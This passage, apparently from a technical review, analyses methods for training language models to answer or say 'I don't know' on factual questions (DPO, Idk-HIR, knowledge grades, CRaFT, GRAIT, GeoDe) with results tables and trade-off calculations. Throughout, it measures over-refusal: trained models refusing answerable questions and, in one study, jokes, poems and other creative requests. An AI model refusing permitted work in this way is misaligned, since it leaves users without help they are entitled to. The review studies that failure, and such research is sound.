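| Best of ten | 38.37 / 40.59 / 78.96 | 20.55 / 47.40 / 67.95 |
| PPO | 35.90 / 40.57 / 76.47 | 23.13 / 42.08 / 65.21 |
| Idk-HIR | 27.36 / 48.55 / 75.91 | 15.40 / 56.90 / 72.30 |

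On TriviaQA, DPO gave 10.7 more right answers per 100 questions than supervised fine-tuning and 7.6 fewer right refusals.

An idealised calculation suggests why the pairs favour answering. Take a group of questions that look alike to the model, with a share $r$ of them labelled unknown, and treat all its answers as a single response. After supervised fine-tuning, by the earlier formula, greedy decoding produces a refusal whenever $r$ is above a quarter if the answers split evenly among three openings. DPO, trained to its minimum, instead multiplies the odds of answering rather than refusing by

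$$\left(\frac{1-r}{r}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 10. At $r = 0.4$ the odds of answering rise by a factor of about 58, and at $r = 0.6$ they fall by the same factor. The cut-off therefore moves towards one half, and the model starts to answer groups in which a quarter to a half of the questions are unknown. It then answers many known questions it had refused, but also some unknown ones. Cheng and colleagues trained for only one pass over the pairs, which would not reach this limit, but their results changed in the predicted direction.

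Cheng and colleagues found that the version of the 70B model with the lowest validation loss in supervised fine-tuning tended to refuse many known questions, so they used the last version instead. This also fits, because a model that matches the label proportions well will have a low loss, but greedy decoding can still make it refuse more often. They suspect a different cause, the safety and helpfulness training that Llama 2 70B Chat had already received.

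The recovered answers came with additional errors. OpenMOSS gives the full breakdown for best-of-ten sampling, which answered 9.51% of the questions wrongly and wrongly refused 11.53%. Compared with supervised fine-tuning, it gave 9.8 more right answers per 100 questions and 3.5 more wrong ones, so it is better only if a wrong answer does less harm than about 2.8 right answers do good. It also has to generate ten responses to every question, while DPO generates one. If about a third of DPO's answers to "unknown" questions were right, as the estimates for the other two methods suggest, DPO gave about 11 wrong answers per 100 questions, or 5 more than supervised fine-tuning.

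All three preference methods have a higher truthful rate than supervised fine-tuning on TriviaQA, because the truthful rate penalises a wrongful refusal as much as a wrong answer. But the strict threshold implies that wrong answers are very serious, and supervised fine-tuning produced fewer of them than best-of-ten sampling.

DPO's score also depends partly on wording, because the program recognises a refusal by looking for the fixed sentence, which the DPO model sometimes failed to reproduce. Cheng and colleagues therefore added a small amount of the ordinary fine-tuning loss, with a weight of 0.01. This raised the truthful rate from 66.14% to 77.89%, probably in part because the program could now recognise more refusals. When the labels came from a threshold of 0.5, the model reproduced the sentence reliably, and adding the loss lowered the truthful rate from 74.28% to 72.39%.

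### Why the advantage reverses on Natural Questions

The models were not trained on Natural Questions, where the original model got 24.65% of the 3,610 test questions right ten times out of ten. DPO again answered more questions than supervised fine-tuning, but this time its truthful rate was 3.4 points lower, because its rate of right answers was 5.0 points higher and its rate of right refusals was 8.4 points lower.

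Cheng and colleagues attribute the reversal to preference training making the model more willing to answer. The loss of right refusals was similar on the two datasets (7.6 and 8.4 points), but Natural Questions had far fewer known questions to recover. If a third of the additional answers to "unknown" questions were right on both datasets, DPO added about two right answers for each additional error on TriviaQA, but slightly less than one on Natural Questions. So the reversal doesn't come only from how the truthful rate is calculated, since making a model more willing to answer helps less when the model knows less.

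Cheng and colleagues also tested the model on 8,857 questions from ALCUNA, a benchmark about artificial entities made by altering the attributes of existing ones. The model refused 98.01% of them after supervised fine-tuning and 98.08% after DPO, but it had already refused 91.67% with a prompt alone. Like R-Tuning's test on unanswerable questions, this one can't reveal over-refusal.

### One model for all thresholds

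Training a separate model for each threshold is inconvenient if users disagree about how bad an error is. Cheng and colleagues therefore trained a single model, Idk-HIR, on all ten datasets and the refusal-only set. HIR stands for hindsight instruction relabeling, an existing method that turns feedback on a response into an instruction.

Each training question begins with an instruction that gives a "knowledge expression confidence level", defined as

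$$\text{level} = 1.1 - \tau$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold of the dataset that the example came from. A level of 1.0 corresponds to a threshold of 0.1 and a level of 0.1 to a threshold of 1.0. At level 0, the target is always a refusal. Unlike the confidence statements in *Alignment for Honesty*, which the model writes before its answer, this number is part of the prompt.

Suppose the model got a question right three times out of ten. The target is an answer at levels 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, and a refusal at the other eight. Each target is binary, but the eleven together record how many of the ten answers were right, so they act as a graded label. The instruction also removes the conflict between targets in MULTISAMPLE, so the model can learn when to answer and when to refuse, instead of just how often.

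Idk-HIR had a slightly higher truthful rate than the separately trained model at every threshold, with similar shares of right answers and right refusals. At a threshold of 1.0, its truthful rate on TriviaQA was 75.91%, against 74.75% for the separately trained model, and its rate on Natural Questions was the highest of any method. The labels change with the threshold, but both models are scored against the same labels at each threshold, so the comparison still holds.

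It is less clear that the graded information caused the improvement. Idk-HIR trained for three passes over eleven datasets, so it was trained on each question about 33 times, while each separate model was trained on it at most ten times. Other training settings also differed, and those differences could easily account for a gain of about one point. At a threshold of 1.0, Idk-HIR also abstained more often on TriviaQA than the separate model. It gave 1.2 fewer right answers per 100 questions and, if a third of its answers to "unknown" questions were right, about 1.7 fewer wrong ones.

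With Idk-HIR, a developer or user can change the threshold without retraining, as they could with a cut-off on a confidence score. This partly meets Kalai and colleagues' later call for a confidence target stated in the instructions. But the level selects a training threshold and does not guarantee the accuracy of the answers. At a threshold of 1.0, by the same estimate, about one in seven of Idk-HIR's answers on TriviaQA was still wrong. A developer who needs a particular accuracy would have to measure it at each level and choose a level accordingly.

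## Four grades of knowledge and the value of partly known questions

Cheng and colleagues' ten-in-ten threshold gave the same label to a question the model answered correctly nine times in ten and one it never answered correctly. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, sorted questions into four grades instead. They mainly studied what happens when fine-tuning teaches a model new facts, and tested refusal only briefly. But *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) notes that abstention training builds on this kind of probe.

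The experiments used the base version of PaLM 2-M, a Google model from 2023. Each question appeared in ten prompts, each opening with a different random set of four solved examples. For each prompt, the model gave one greedy answer and 16 answers sampled at temperature 0.5. Let $P_0$ be the share of the 10 greedy answers that are right and $P_s$ the share of the 160 sampled answers that are right.

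| Grade | Definition | Example question (reference answer) | What the model answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | $P_0 = 1$ | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | Ernest Holmes under every prompt |
| MaybeKnown | $0 < P_0 < 1$ | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | Punta Gorda under some prompts, Belmopan under others |
| WeaklyKnown | $P_0 = 0$, $P_s > 0$ | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | Greedy answers such as film director and actor, with "journalist" among the samples |
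| Unknown | $P_0 = 0$, $P_s = 0$ | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | Louisiana, New Mexico, Texas and other wrong places |

MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown questions are both partly known, but greedy decoding sometimes gives the right answer to a MaybeKnown question and never to a WeaklyKnown one. Grading by greedy answers removes the earlier mismatch between sampled labels and greedy tests, because a question is usually HighlyKnown if its right answer is the model's most probable one, even when most samples are wrong.

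A question avoids the Unknown grade if the model answers it correctly just once in 170 attempts. A model that is right only about 0.4% of the time has an even chance of doing so.

### What new facts do to old ones

The questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset generated from Wikidata facts such as who founded an organisation or where a place is. Gekhman and colleagues varied the share of Unknown questions in the training set while keeping its size fixed, and used the reference answer as the target for every question. The test questions covered different facts, so memorising the training answers could not help.

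The model learned the Unknown answers much more slowly than the others. Test accuracy peaked when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the Unknown ones, then fell as it learned the rest. A linear formula fitted the results well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the size of the training set, and the other two counts include only examples the model has learned. Accuracy falls by about 0.8 points when the share of learned Unknown examples in the training set rises by 10 percentage points. On question types absent from training, the effect was smaller (a coefficient of 3.0 instead of 8.3) but still negative, so learning where unfamiliar places are can make a model worse at naming the founders of companies.

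### The best single grade to train on

Gekhman and colleagues then trained on each grade separately, and on a mix of the grades in the dataset's natural proportions. Each cell below gives test accuracy in percent, first at the best point in training and then after the model had learned the whole training set.

| Training set | All test questions | HighlyKnown | MaybeKnown | WeaklyKnown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
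| HighlyKnown | 40.5 / 40.0 | 98.7 / 98.4 | 60.1 / 58.8 | 9.0 / 8.5 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 / 43.2 | 98.4 / 97.5 | 69.9 / 68.2 | 12.1 / 12.9 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 / 35.4 | 95.0 / 73.5 | 59.2 / 55.8 | 8.6 / 17.2 |
| Unknown | 37.5 / 25.8 | 95.6 / 55.8 | 52.9 / 36.6 | 6.5 / 12.2 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 / 41.8 | 98.0 / 95.5 | 67.6 / 61.7 | 14.1 / 14.8 |

Training on MaybeKnown questions worked best. Compared with training on HighlyKnown questions, it raised accuracy on MaybeKnown test questions by about 10 points and barely lowered it on HighlyKnown ones. One explanation is that a model trained only on facts it recalls easily gets no practice at retrieving those it recalls less reliably. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that MaybeKnown examples are important for handling such questions at test time.

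This doesn't apply to all partly known questions. Training on WeaklyKnown questions gave worse results than training on HighlyKnown ones, and by the end of training the model had lost about a quarter of the facts it used to get right every time. In that respect, training on WeaklyKnown facts is more like training on new ones. The natural mix also matched the MaybeKnown set when training stopped at the right moment, so a training set seems to need some MaybeKnown questions but doesn't have to consist entirely of them. HighlyKnown facts probably concern more famous subjects, and the experiment can't rule out that a model trained on such a narrow set generalises badly for that reason alone.

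These results came from a single model, but newer experiments support the main point. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, sorted questions into five bands by sampled accuracy and trained Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on one band at a time. With 1,920 training questions, Llama 3 8B did best after training on questions it had got right between a quarter and half of the time. It averaged 57.5% across the five test bands, compared with 53.9% after training on the best-known band and 45.5% after training on questions it never got right. Compared with training on the best-known band, it scored 12 points higher on test questions it had got right at most a quarter of the time and 2.5 points lower on the best-known questions. The ordering was the same for the 70B model.

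Partly known facts are also the easiest to lose. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on equal numbers of HighlyKnown and Unknown facts. Compared with before fine-tuning, accuracy fell by about 13 points on other HighlyKnown facts and from 64% to 43% on MaybeKnown facts. Leaving out the Unknown facts kept MaybeKnown accuracy at about 60% but cut WeaklyKnown accuracy from roughly 16% to under 5%, whereas training that included them left it at 14%. The table above shows the same oddity. After full training, the model trained on Unknown facts answered 12.2% of WeaklyKnown questions correctly, against 8.5% for the one trained on HighlyKnown facts.

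Kaplan and colleagues attribute most of the forgetting to interference between similar facts. New facts about invented entities with realistic names caused forgetting, but facts about random identifiers caused almost none, even with a million of them. If the forgetting came from a general habit of guessing, the names should not matter much. Training a model to answer "I don't know" adds no new fact, so it should avoid this interference. Kang and colleagues' blind guess may still explain what a model writes about subjects it never learned.

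Large, recent models also hold some knowledge weakly. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the passage that leads up to it, and as known if the model could usually answer all four of their questions about it, two of which were reversed. Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first. Because the test is strict, models can presumably give many of these facts in one direction or wording but not another. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that the models could not recall directly. Training a reasoning model on labels made from answers given without reasoning would therefore teach it to refuse questions that it could work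 out.

These findings make a strict threshold look more harmful. When the target for a MaybeKnown question is a refusal, the model learns to refuse it and may also get worse at recalling similar facts when it does answer. Leaving such questions out, as two later methods do, avoids the first problem but not necessarily the second. But none of these experiments trained a model on refusals and partly known questions together, so the size of the second effect in abstention training is unknown.

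### Relabelling unknown facts

In their one test of refusal, Gekhman and colleagues used a training set with equal numbers of known and Unknown questions, with the answers to the Unknown ones replaced by "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. The table converts these percentages to outcomes per 100 test questions.

| Target for Unknown questions | Best point: right / wrong / refused | After full training: right / wrong / refused |
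|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | 43.0 / 57.0 / 0 | 38.8 / 61.2 / 0 |
| "I don't know" | 36.3 / 22.4 / 41.3 | 34.4 / 21.2 / 44.4 |

At the best point, the relabelled model gave about 7 fewer right answers and 35 fewer wrong ones than the model trained on reference answers, a ratio of five errors avoided for each right answer lost. After full training the ratio was nine to one, because the model trained on reference answers had become worse. The relabelled model's accuracy on the questions it answered stayed at 61.8%, which fits the idea that training a model to refuse doesn't damage the facts it already knows.

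The trained model's refusals were still less selective than the labels. The accuracies by grade imply that about a third of the test questions were Unknown. Refusing exactly those would have left about 42 right answers and 23 wrong ones. The trained model made nearly the same number of errors but gave about 6 fewer right answers. Half of its training targets were refusals, which may have made it refuse too often on a test set with fewer Unknown questions.

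The study defines four grades, but this test used only two labels, and HighlyKnown, MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown questions all had answers as targets. *Refine Knowledge of Large Language Models via Adaptive Contrastive Learning* separates a middle group in abstention training, with one accuracy threshold above it and one below. But the preferred response for this group is still a correct answer, so only the lower threshold determines whether the model is trained to answer or refuse.

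### Sorting claims instead of questions

A response to an ordinary request can contain many facts, some known and some not. Becker and colleagues therefore have another model split each training response into claims, about 18 on average. They always keep the roughly 38% of claims that need no stored knowledge. Each remaining claim goes through the test described earlier, in which five questions are each asked twice. The claim passes only if at least two questions get a supporting answer and at most two get a contradicting one.

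The accuracy a claim needs to pass depends on whether the wrong answers contradict it or are merely off the subject. Suppose every answer is right with the same probability, independently of the others. If every wrong answer contradicts the claim, at least three questions need two right answers each, and the claim has a 50% chance of passing at an accuracy of about 0.71. If wrong answers are merely off the subject, it has the same chance at an accuracy of about 0.17. Many partly known claims pass in both cases.

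Becker and colleagues also trained Qwen 3 4B with looser and stricter versions of the rule, keeping the number of refusals in the training data at 100. They tested the models on biographies and on WildHalu, which covers 500 varied subjects, most of them more familiar to the model than the people in the biographies. The counts of unsupported claims below are calculated from the reported percentages.

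| A claim needs support from | Claims kept | WildHalu: supported / unsupported | Biographies: supported / unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 83.2% | 6,603 / 1,560 | 3,854 / 5,110 |
| Two questions (default) | 79.4% | 6,006 / 1,250 | 2,989 / 3,820 |
| Three questions, both answers each | 53.6% | 5,206 / 1,120 | 3,198 / 3,220 |

On WildHalu, the strictest rule lost 800 supported claims and avoided only about 130 unsupported ones, so keeping partly known claims in the training data was worthwhile unless one unsupported claim does more harm than six supported claims do good. On biographies, the strictest rule produced more supported claims and fewer unsupported ones. These results only weakly support Gekhman and colleagues' case for the partly known group, because the stricter rule also left fewer and shorter training responses, and each result comes from one training run.

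A yes-or-no rule also handles some partly known claims oddly. One training response stated that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. The base model gave the right year in nine of ten answers, but three answers named the wrong city, each in response to a different question, and the rule discarded the claim. The rule kept a nearly identical claim that only four answers supported, because none contradicted it. Of the 8,199 claims it discarded, 19% had no contradicting answer.

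### Refusals need a contrast

To isolate the effect of unknown claims, Becker and colleagues built three training sets that differed only in the claims inside 1,777 of the responses. The prompts and the other 302 responses, all refusals, were the same in each set. The table shows how the trained models responded to 500 prompts in each test.

| Known share of claims needing knowledge | WildHalu: refusals / supported / unsupported claims | Biographies: refusals / supported / unsupported claims |
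|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97 / 5,418 / 980 | 214 / 2,679 / 2,490 |
| 50% | 45 / 5,806 / 1,570 | 13 / 4,268 / 6,540 |
| 0% | 22 / 4,458 / 1,190 | 4 / 3,680 / 5,730 |

The training data for all three models included 302 refusals, yet the first model refused 214 biographies and the second only 13. When the training answers also contain many unknown claims, unfamiliarity with a subject no longer predicts a refusal, so the model has little from which to learn when to refuse. On biographies, raising the known share from 50% to 100% removed about 2.5 unsupported claims for each supported claim lost.

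Both studies found that training on answers with unknown facts makes a model less reliable, and that replacing or removing those facts helps. They differ on how the damage grows. Gekhman and colleagues found a steady decline as the model learned more Unknown examples, whereas here models trained on answers with half or none of their claims known were almost equally inaccurate. This may be because the studies measured different things. Forgetting can build up with each unknown fact, while the cue to refuse may be gone once half of the claims are unknown.

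### Precision and recall on UnknownBench

UnknownBench has equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. FalseQA's unanswerable questions have false premises, NEC's are about invented concepts, and RefuNQ's are Natural Questions items with a noun replaced by an invented word. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions that the model refuses, and precision is the share of its refusals that fall on unanswerable questions. The share of answerable questions refused can be calculated from these two figures because the halves are equal. Each cell compares ordinary fine-tuning with training on known claims under the default rule.

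| Test | Recall | Precision | Answerable questions refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 56.6 → 64.1 | 83.1 → 74.0 | 11.5 → 22.5 | 67.4 → 68.7 |
| NEC | 43.9 → 66.3 | 79.0 → 71.4 | 11.7 → 26.6 | 56.4 → 68.8 |
| RefuNQ | 50.7 → 79.1 | 67.7 → 62.6 | 24.2 → 47.3 | 58.0 → 69.9 |

Becker and colleagues emphasise F1, which combines precision and recall and rises on all three tests. But a model that refused every question would score 66.7, and the new scores are only slightly better. The additional refusals were not very selective either. On RefuNQ, 55% of them fell on unanswerable questions, and on FalseQA only about 40% did, which is worse than chance. NEC showed the clearest improvement, with 60% of the additional refusals falling on unanswerable questions.

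Refusing an answerable question doesn't always lose a right answer, since a 4B model would get many of them wrong. The refusals look much better on biographies. Of the 248 people whom only the new model refused to describe, the model with ordinary fine-tuning had made mostly false claims about 224 and written a mostly accurate biography of one. The WildHalu results were less favourable. The new model refused to describe Lovenox, a blood thinner, although all 21 claims in the ordinary model's description were right. It also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, most of them requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing. The rewriting step had turned the answers to some such requests into refusals in the training data, so the problem there comes more from how the targets were prepared than from the threshold.

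### Where four grades would matter for refusal

Neither study compares four grades with two for abstention. Gekhman and colleagues' refusal test merges three of the grades, and Becker and colleagues list their own binary treatment of knowledge as a limitation. The accuracies by grade do, however, show when the extra grades could change a decision. This table uses the model trained on MaybeKnown questions, at its best point:

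| Grade of test question | Accuracy | Right answers lost per error avoided by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 98.4% | About 60 |
| MaybeKnown | 69.9% | 2.3 |
| WeaklyKnown | 12.1% | 0.14 |
| Unknown | 1.0% | 0.01 |

If an error cancels between 0.14 and 2.3 right answers, the best policy is to answer questions in the top two grades and refuse those in the bottom two. A binary label can express this policy and requires only the ten greedy answers, since a question belongs in the top two grades if any of them is right. If an error cancels five right answers, the model should refuse MaybeKnown questions too, which is still a binary rule but with a different cutoff.

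Four grades are more useful when the penalty for a wrong answer is unknown during training, but even then they are coarse. MaybeKnown covers everything from one correct greedy answer in ten to nine in ten, the range where the decision to answer or abstain depends most on the penalty. A stated confidence, like the percentages in *Alignment for Honesty*, would distinguish between questions within that range. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025), a study of how many new facts a model can absorb, uses only three grades, based on whether the model is right under all, some or none of the prompts.

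## CRaFT and GeoDe, leaving out questions near the boundary

A partly known question has no good training target when the only options are "answer" and "refuse". Training the model to answer it teaches the model to answer similar questions that it will often get wrong, while training it to refuse teaches it to refuse questions that it would often have got right. CRaFT, from October 2024, and GeoDe, from April 2026, avoid this problem by dropping the questions that are hardest to classify.

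### Similar questions with opposite labels

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, blame over-refusal on training questions that the model treats as similar but that have opposite labels. In the version published at the AAAI conference, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with two airports. When asked which city Chicago O'Hare International Airport is in, the model correctly answers "Chicago". It gives the same answer for Chicago Rockford International Airport, where the reference answer is Rockford. The usual recipe keeps "Chicago" as the training target for the first question and changes the target for the second to "I don't know". Because the two questions are so similar, the model may learn to refuse both.

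To measure how common this is, Zhu and colleagues compare the questions' hidden states, the lists of numbers that the model computes internally as it reads. For each unknown question, they find the known question with the most similar hidden state. The conflict rate is the share of unknown questions for which this similarity exceeds a cut-off $s$:

$$\text{conflict rate} = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{i \in U} \mathbf{1}\!\left(\max_{j \in K} \cos(r_i, r_j) > s\right)$$

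Here $U$ and $K$ are the sets of unknown and known questions, $r$ is a question's hidden state, and the cosine is 1 when two hidden states point in the same direction. With $s = 0.97$, they found substantial conflict under ordinary labels, and less when they used CRaFT's certainty rule to choose the questions. The conflict rate rises with the number of known questions, because each one is another chance of a close match, so the rate can be compared only between training sets of similar size.

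Conflicting labels can cause too few refusals as well as too many. By the earlier calculation, a model that can't tell a group of questions apart learns to refuse them in proportion to the refusals among their targets. If most of the group is known and the answers begin the same way, greedy decoding will answer every question, including the one about Rockford.

### Which questions CRaFT keeps

CRaFT measures accuracy and certainty for each question. For open questions, accuracy is the sampled accuracy over ten answers, and certainty is the average similarity in meaning between pairs of those answers, whether or not they are right. For four-option questions, accuracy is the probability the model assigns to the right option, and certainty is higher when the probability is concentrated on fewer options.

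1. Split the questions at an accuracy threshold, for which Zhu and colleagues' counts use 0.5.
2. From the known questions, keep the most certain ones with their answers.
3. From the unknown questions, keep the least certain ones and replace their answers with "I don't know".
4. Drop the rest.

Zhu and colleagues also blame outdated labels, because fine-tuning can enable a model to answer a question whose target is still a refusal. Before step 3, CRaFT therefore fine-tunes a copy of the model on the model's most certain correct answers, then drops the unknown questions that the copy answers more accurately than the original did.

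CRaFT can keep partly known questions because certainty differs from accuracy. Suppose the model answers one question correctly four times in ten and gives six different wrong answers, but gives the same wrong answer to a second question every time. The model is more certain about the second question, so CRaFT would drop it first and might keep the partly known one with a refusal as its target. Dropping such questions removes conflicts like the one between the airports, if the model is sure that Rockford's airport is in Chicago. But it also leaves the model with little training in refusing the questions it gets wrong most confidently.

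### The price in the Truthful Helpfulness Score

Zhu and colleagues compare methods with a new measure, the Truthful Helpfulness Score. They define it with the areas of triangles on a graph of right and wrong answers, but it simplifies to

$$\text{THS} = R - W\,\frac{R_0}{W_0}$$

where $R$ and $W$ are the trained model's shares of right and wrong answers, and $R_0$ and $W_0$ are the starting model's. One error therefore cancels $R_0/W_0$ right answers. Putting this price into the formula $c/(1+c)$ gives an implied threshold of

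$$\frac{R_0}{R_0 + W_0}$$

which is the starting model's accuracy on the questions it answers. The honesty score of Yang and colleagues has the same implied threshold. In fact, if training only turns answers into refusals, the new score equals $R_0$ times the difference between prudence and over-conservativeness.

The two scores differ when training also turns right answers into wrong ones or the reverse. In an invented example from Zhu and colleagues, two models each get 30 questions in 100 right, but the first gets 20 wrong and the second 15. The honesty score is slightly higher for the first model (80.0 against 79.4), while the Truthful Helpfulness Score is higher for the second.

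The starting model always scores 0. As with the honesty score, refusing at random doesn't help, but how much an error counts depends on the dataset. For LLaMA3-8B, an error cancels about 2 right answers on MMLU and TriviaQA, 4.1 on ARC-Challenge (a set of school science questions) and 0.7 on Natural Questions. Making the model more cautious can therefore raise its score on one dataset and lower it on another, even if the model gets no better or worse at choosing which questions to refuse.

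### More refusals instead of fewer

The table compares CRaFT with plain thresholding, which sorts questions by accuracy alone. Each cell gives the percentages of questions answered correctly, answered incorrectly and refused, with the Truthful Helpfulness Score in brackets. The middle column shows results with the certainty filter but without the check for stale labels.

| Model and test | Plain threshold | Certainty filter only | Full CRaFT |
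|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, MMLU | 44.5 / 39.6 / 15.9 (11.3) | 39.7 / 31.0 / 29.3 (13.0) | 43.9 / 36.4 / 19.7 (12.5) |
| LLaMA3-8B, MMLU | 63.9 / 21.6 / 14.5 (20.4) | 57.5 / 15.3 / 27.2 (27.2) | 53.3 / 9.6 / 37.1 (34.0) |
| LLaMA2-7B, TriviaQA | 41.3 / 18.3 / 40.4 (19.7) | 45.2 / 20.5 / 34.3 (21.1) | 38.5 / 12.9 / 48.6 (23.3) |
| LLaMA3-8B, TriviaQA | 45.4 / 13.2 / 41.4 (18.8) | 49.1 / 18.0 / 32.9 (12.8) | 43.5 / 10.9 / 45.6 (21.5) |

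CRaFT refused more questions than plain thresholding and gave fewer right answers in all four rows, although Zhu and colleagues conclude that it reduces over-refusal. The largest change was on MMLU with LLaMA3-8B, where right answers fell from 63.9% to 53.3% and errors from 21.6% to 9.6%. CRaFT avoided 1.1 errors there for each right answer lost, which is a good trade only if preventing an error is worth more than about 0.9 right answers.

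The score rose by 13.6 points in that row mainly because each error cancels two right answers. If an error cancels only one, plain thresholding scores 42.3, the certainty filter 42.2 and full CRaFT 43.7. On TriviaQA with the same model, the three are again within 1.5 points. The effect of the weight on errors is even clearer on ARC-Challenge, where CRaFT gave 5.3 fewer right answers and 3.5 fewer errors per 100 questions, but its score rose from 12.2 to 21.4.

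On MMLU, CRaFT's additional refusals lost roughly one right answer for each error avoided. If the plainly thresholded model had refused more questions at random, it would have lost about three. A stricter accuracy threshold should also do better than random refusal, but Zhu and colleagues didn't test one.

The certainty filter reduced over-refusal on TriviaQA. With the filter, LLaMA3-8B gave 3.7 more right answers and 4.8 more wrong ones per 100 questions. Its score fell from 18.8 to 12.8 because it refused less, which is what Zhu and colleagues designed the filter to achieve. On MMLU, where they count the filter as a success, it made both models refuse more.

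### Where the cut-off lands

Dropping questions doesn't tell the model where to stop answering. As a simple illustration, suppose the model can detect how familiar a question is, and that familiarity $s$ is normally distributed in both groups of training questions, with mean $m_K$ for the known group, mean $m_U$ for the unknown group and variance $\sigma^2$ for each. If there are $n_K$ known and $n_U$ unknown examples, a model that learns the labels well will be equally likely to answer or refuse at

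$$s^* = \frac{m_K + m_U}{2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{m_K - m_U}\,\log\frac{n_U}{n_K}$$

and will tend to refuse below that point. The first term is the midpoint between the groups, and the second raises the cut-off when refusals outnumber answers. The accuracy of the dropped questions doesn't appear. Keeping only the surest known questions raises $m_K$, which tends to make the model refuse more, while keeping only the least certain unknown questions lowers $m_U$ and tends to make it answer more.

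This may explain why the certainty filter had opposite effects on the two datasets. CRaFT's training sets had four refusals for every answer. For MMLU with LLaMA3-8B, the filter selected 1,000 of the roughly 8,900 known questions and 4,000 of the 5,175 unknown ones. It kept only the most certain 11% of the known questions but 77% of the unknown ones, so the cut-off probably rose. For TriviaQA, it kept about 4% of the known questions and 19% of the unknown ones, and filtering both groups heavily may have lowered the cut-off.

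The full CRaFT result on MMLU is harder to interpret because, by the paper's counts, the check for stale labels left at most about 1,600 unknown questions, which is too few for a training set of the stated size and mix.

Some of the same researchers tested the choice of known questions directly. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *GRAIT*, sorted questions at an accuracy of 0.5 and trained LLaMA3-8B with three different choices of known examples:

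| Known questions kept | MMLU: right / wrong / refused | ARC-Challenge: right / wrong / refused |
|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 50.4 / 6.9 / 42.7 | 70.2 / 8.7 / 21.1 |
| Random | 61.4 / 20.5 / 18.1 | 78.7 / 15.6 / 5.7 |
| Lowest accuracy | 64.0 / 25.3 / 10.7 | 79.7 / 19.0 / 1.3 |

When the known examples were only just above the threshold, the model rarely refused. Zhu and colleagues suggest that these examples resemble the unknown ones, so their opposite labels make it harder for the model to learn refusal. Conflicting labels led to under-refusal in this test, whereas the CRaFT paper attributes over-refusal to them.

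Training a model to answer partly known questions seems to keep its cut-off for answering low. Compared with training on the highest-accuracy examples, training on the lowest-accuracy ones gave 13.6 more right answers and 18.4 more wrong answers per 100 MMLU questions. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer does less than about 0.7 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

The training method can move the cut-off even further. The researchers trained all of the model's parameters for the CRaFT results on TriviaQA. When they repeated the training with LoRA for the GRAIT paper, CRaFT's results with LLaMA3-8B went from 43.5% right and 10.9% wrong to 57.8% right and 27.7% wrong. Its score was 2.0, below the 12.0 that the untrained model got with a prompt permitting refusal.

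GRAIT selects refusal examples by their gradients, which show how training on an example would change the model. Examples that more strongly teach the model to refuse unknown questions also more strongly teach it to refuse known ones (a correlation of 0.886). Zhu and colleagues therefore conclude that training can reduce over-refusal but not eliminate it.

### GeoDe and distance from a boundary

An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, select questions by the model's hidden states instead of by repeated sampling. Their method, GeoDe, has the model answer 10,000 TriviaQA questions once each. They then train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a hidden state $x$ whether the model's answer is right:

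$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad z = w \cdot x + b$$

The probe learns the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. Its boundary is where $z = 0$, and a question's distance from that boundary is $|z| / \lVert w \rVert$. An and colleagues compute this distance for the remaining TriviaQA training questions and keep the farthest 25%. Questions on the known side keep their reference answers, and those on the unknown side get "I don't know" as the answer.

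Since $z = \log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, the questions farthest from the boundary have a predicted probability of a right answer closest to 0 or 1. The boundary is at a probability of 0.5, so the labels imply a score in which one wrong answer cancels one right answer. One version of GeoDe uses the hidden state at the end of the question, and another uses the hidden state at the end of the model's answer.

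An and colleagues report a reliability score, which is the harmonic mean of an F1 score for right answers and an F1 score for refusals. For both scores, they treat a question as known if the original model answered it correctly. The table compares R-Tuning, labels from the probe without the distance filter, and GeoDe. The last two use the hidden state at the end of the question.

| Test | Llama3-8B: R-Tuning / no filter / GeoDe | Qwen3-8B: R-Tuning / no filter / GeoDe |
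|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 74.4 / 75.7 / 77.1 | 75.0 / 73.3 / 77.6 |
| Natural Questions | 58.7 / 62.5 / 64.0 | 58.7 / 59.4 / 61.6 |
| SciQ | 63.5 / 64.5 / 68.3 | 59.3 / 58.5 / 59.8 |
| SimpleQA | 25.4 / 22.6 / 30.7 | 21.0 / 21.0 / 21.7 |

GeoDe has the highest score in every row, although two of its gains over R-Tuning with Qwen3-8B are under one point. The filter accounts for much of the improvement, since the probe's labels alone didn't consistently beat R-Tuning.

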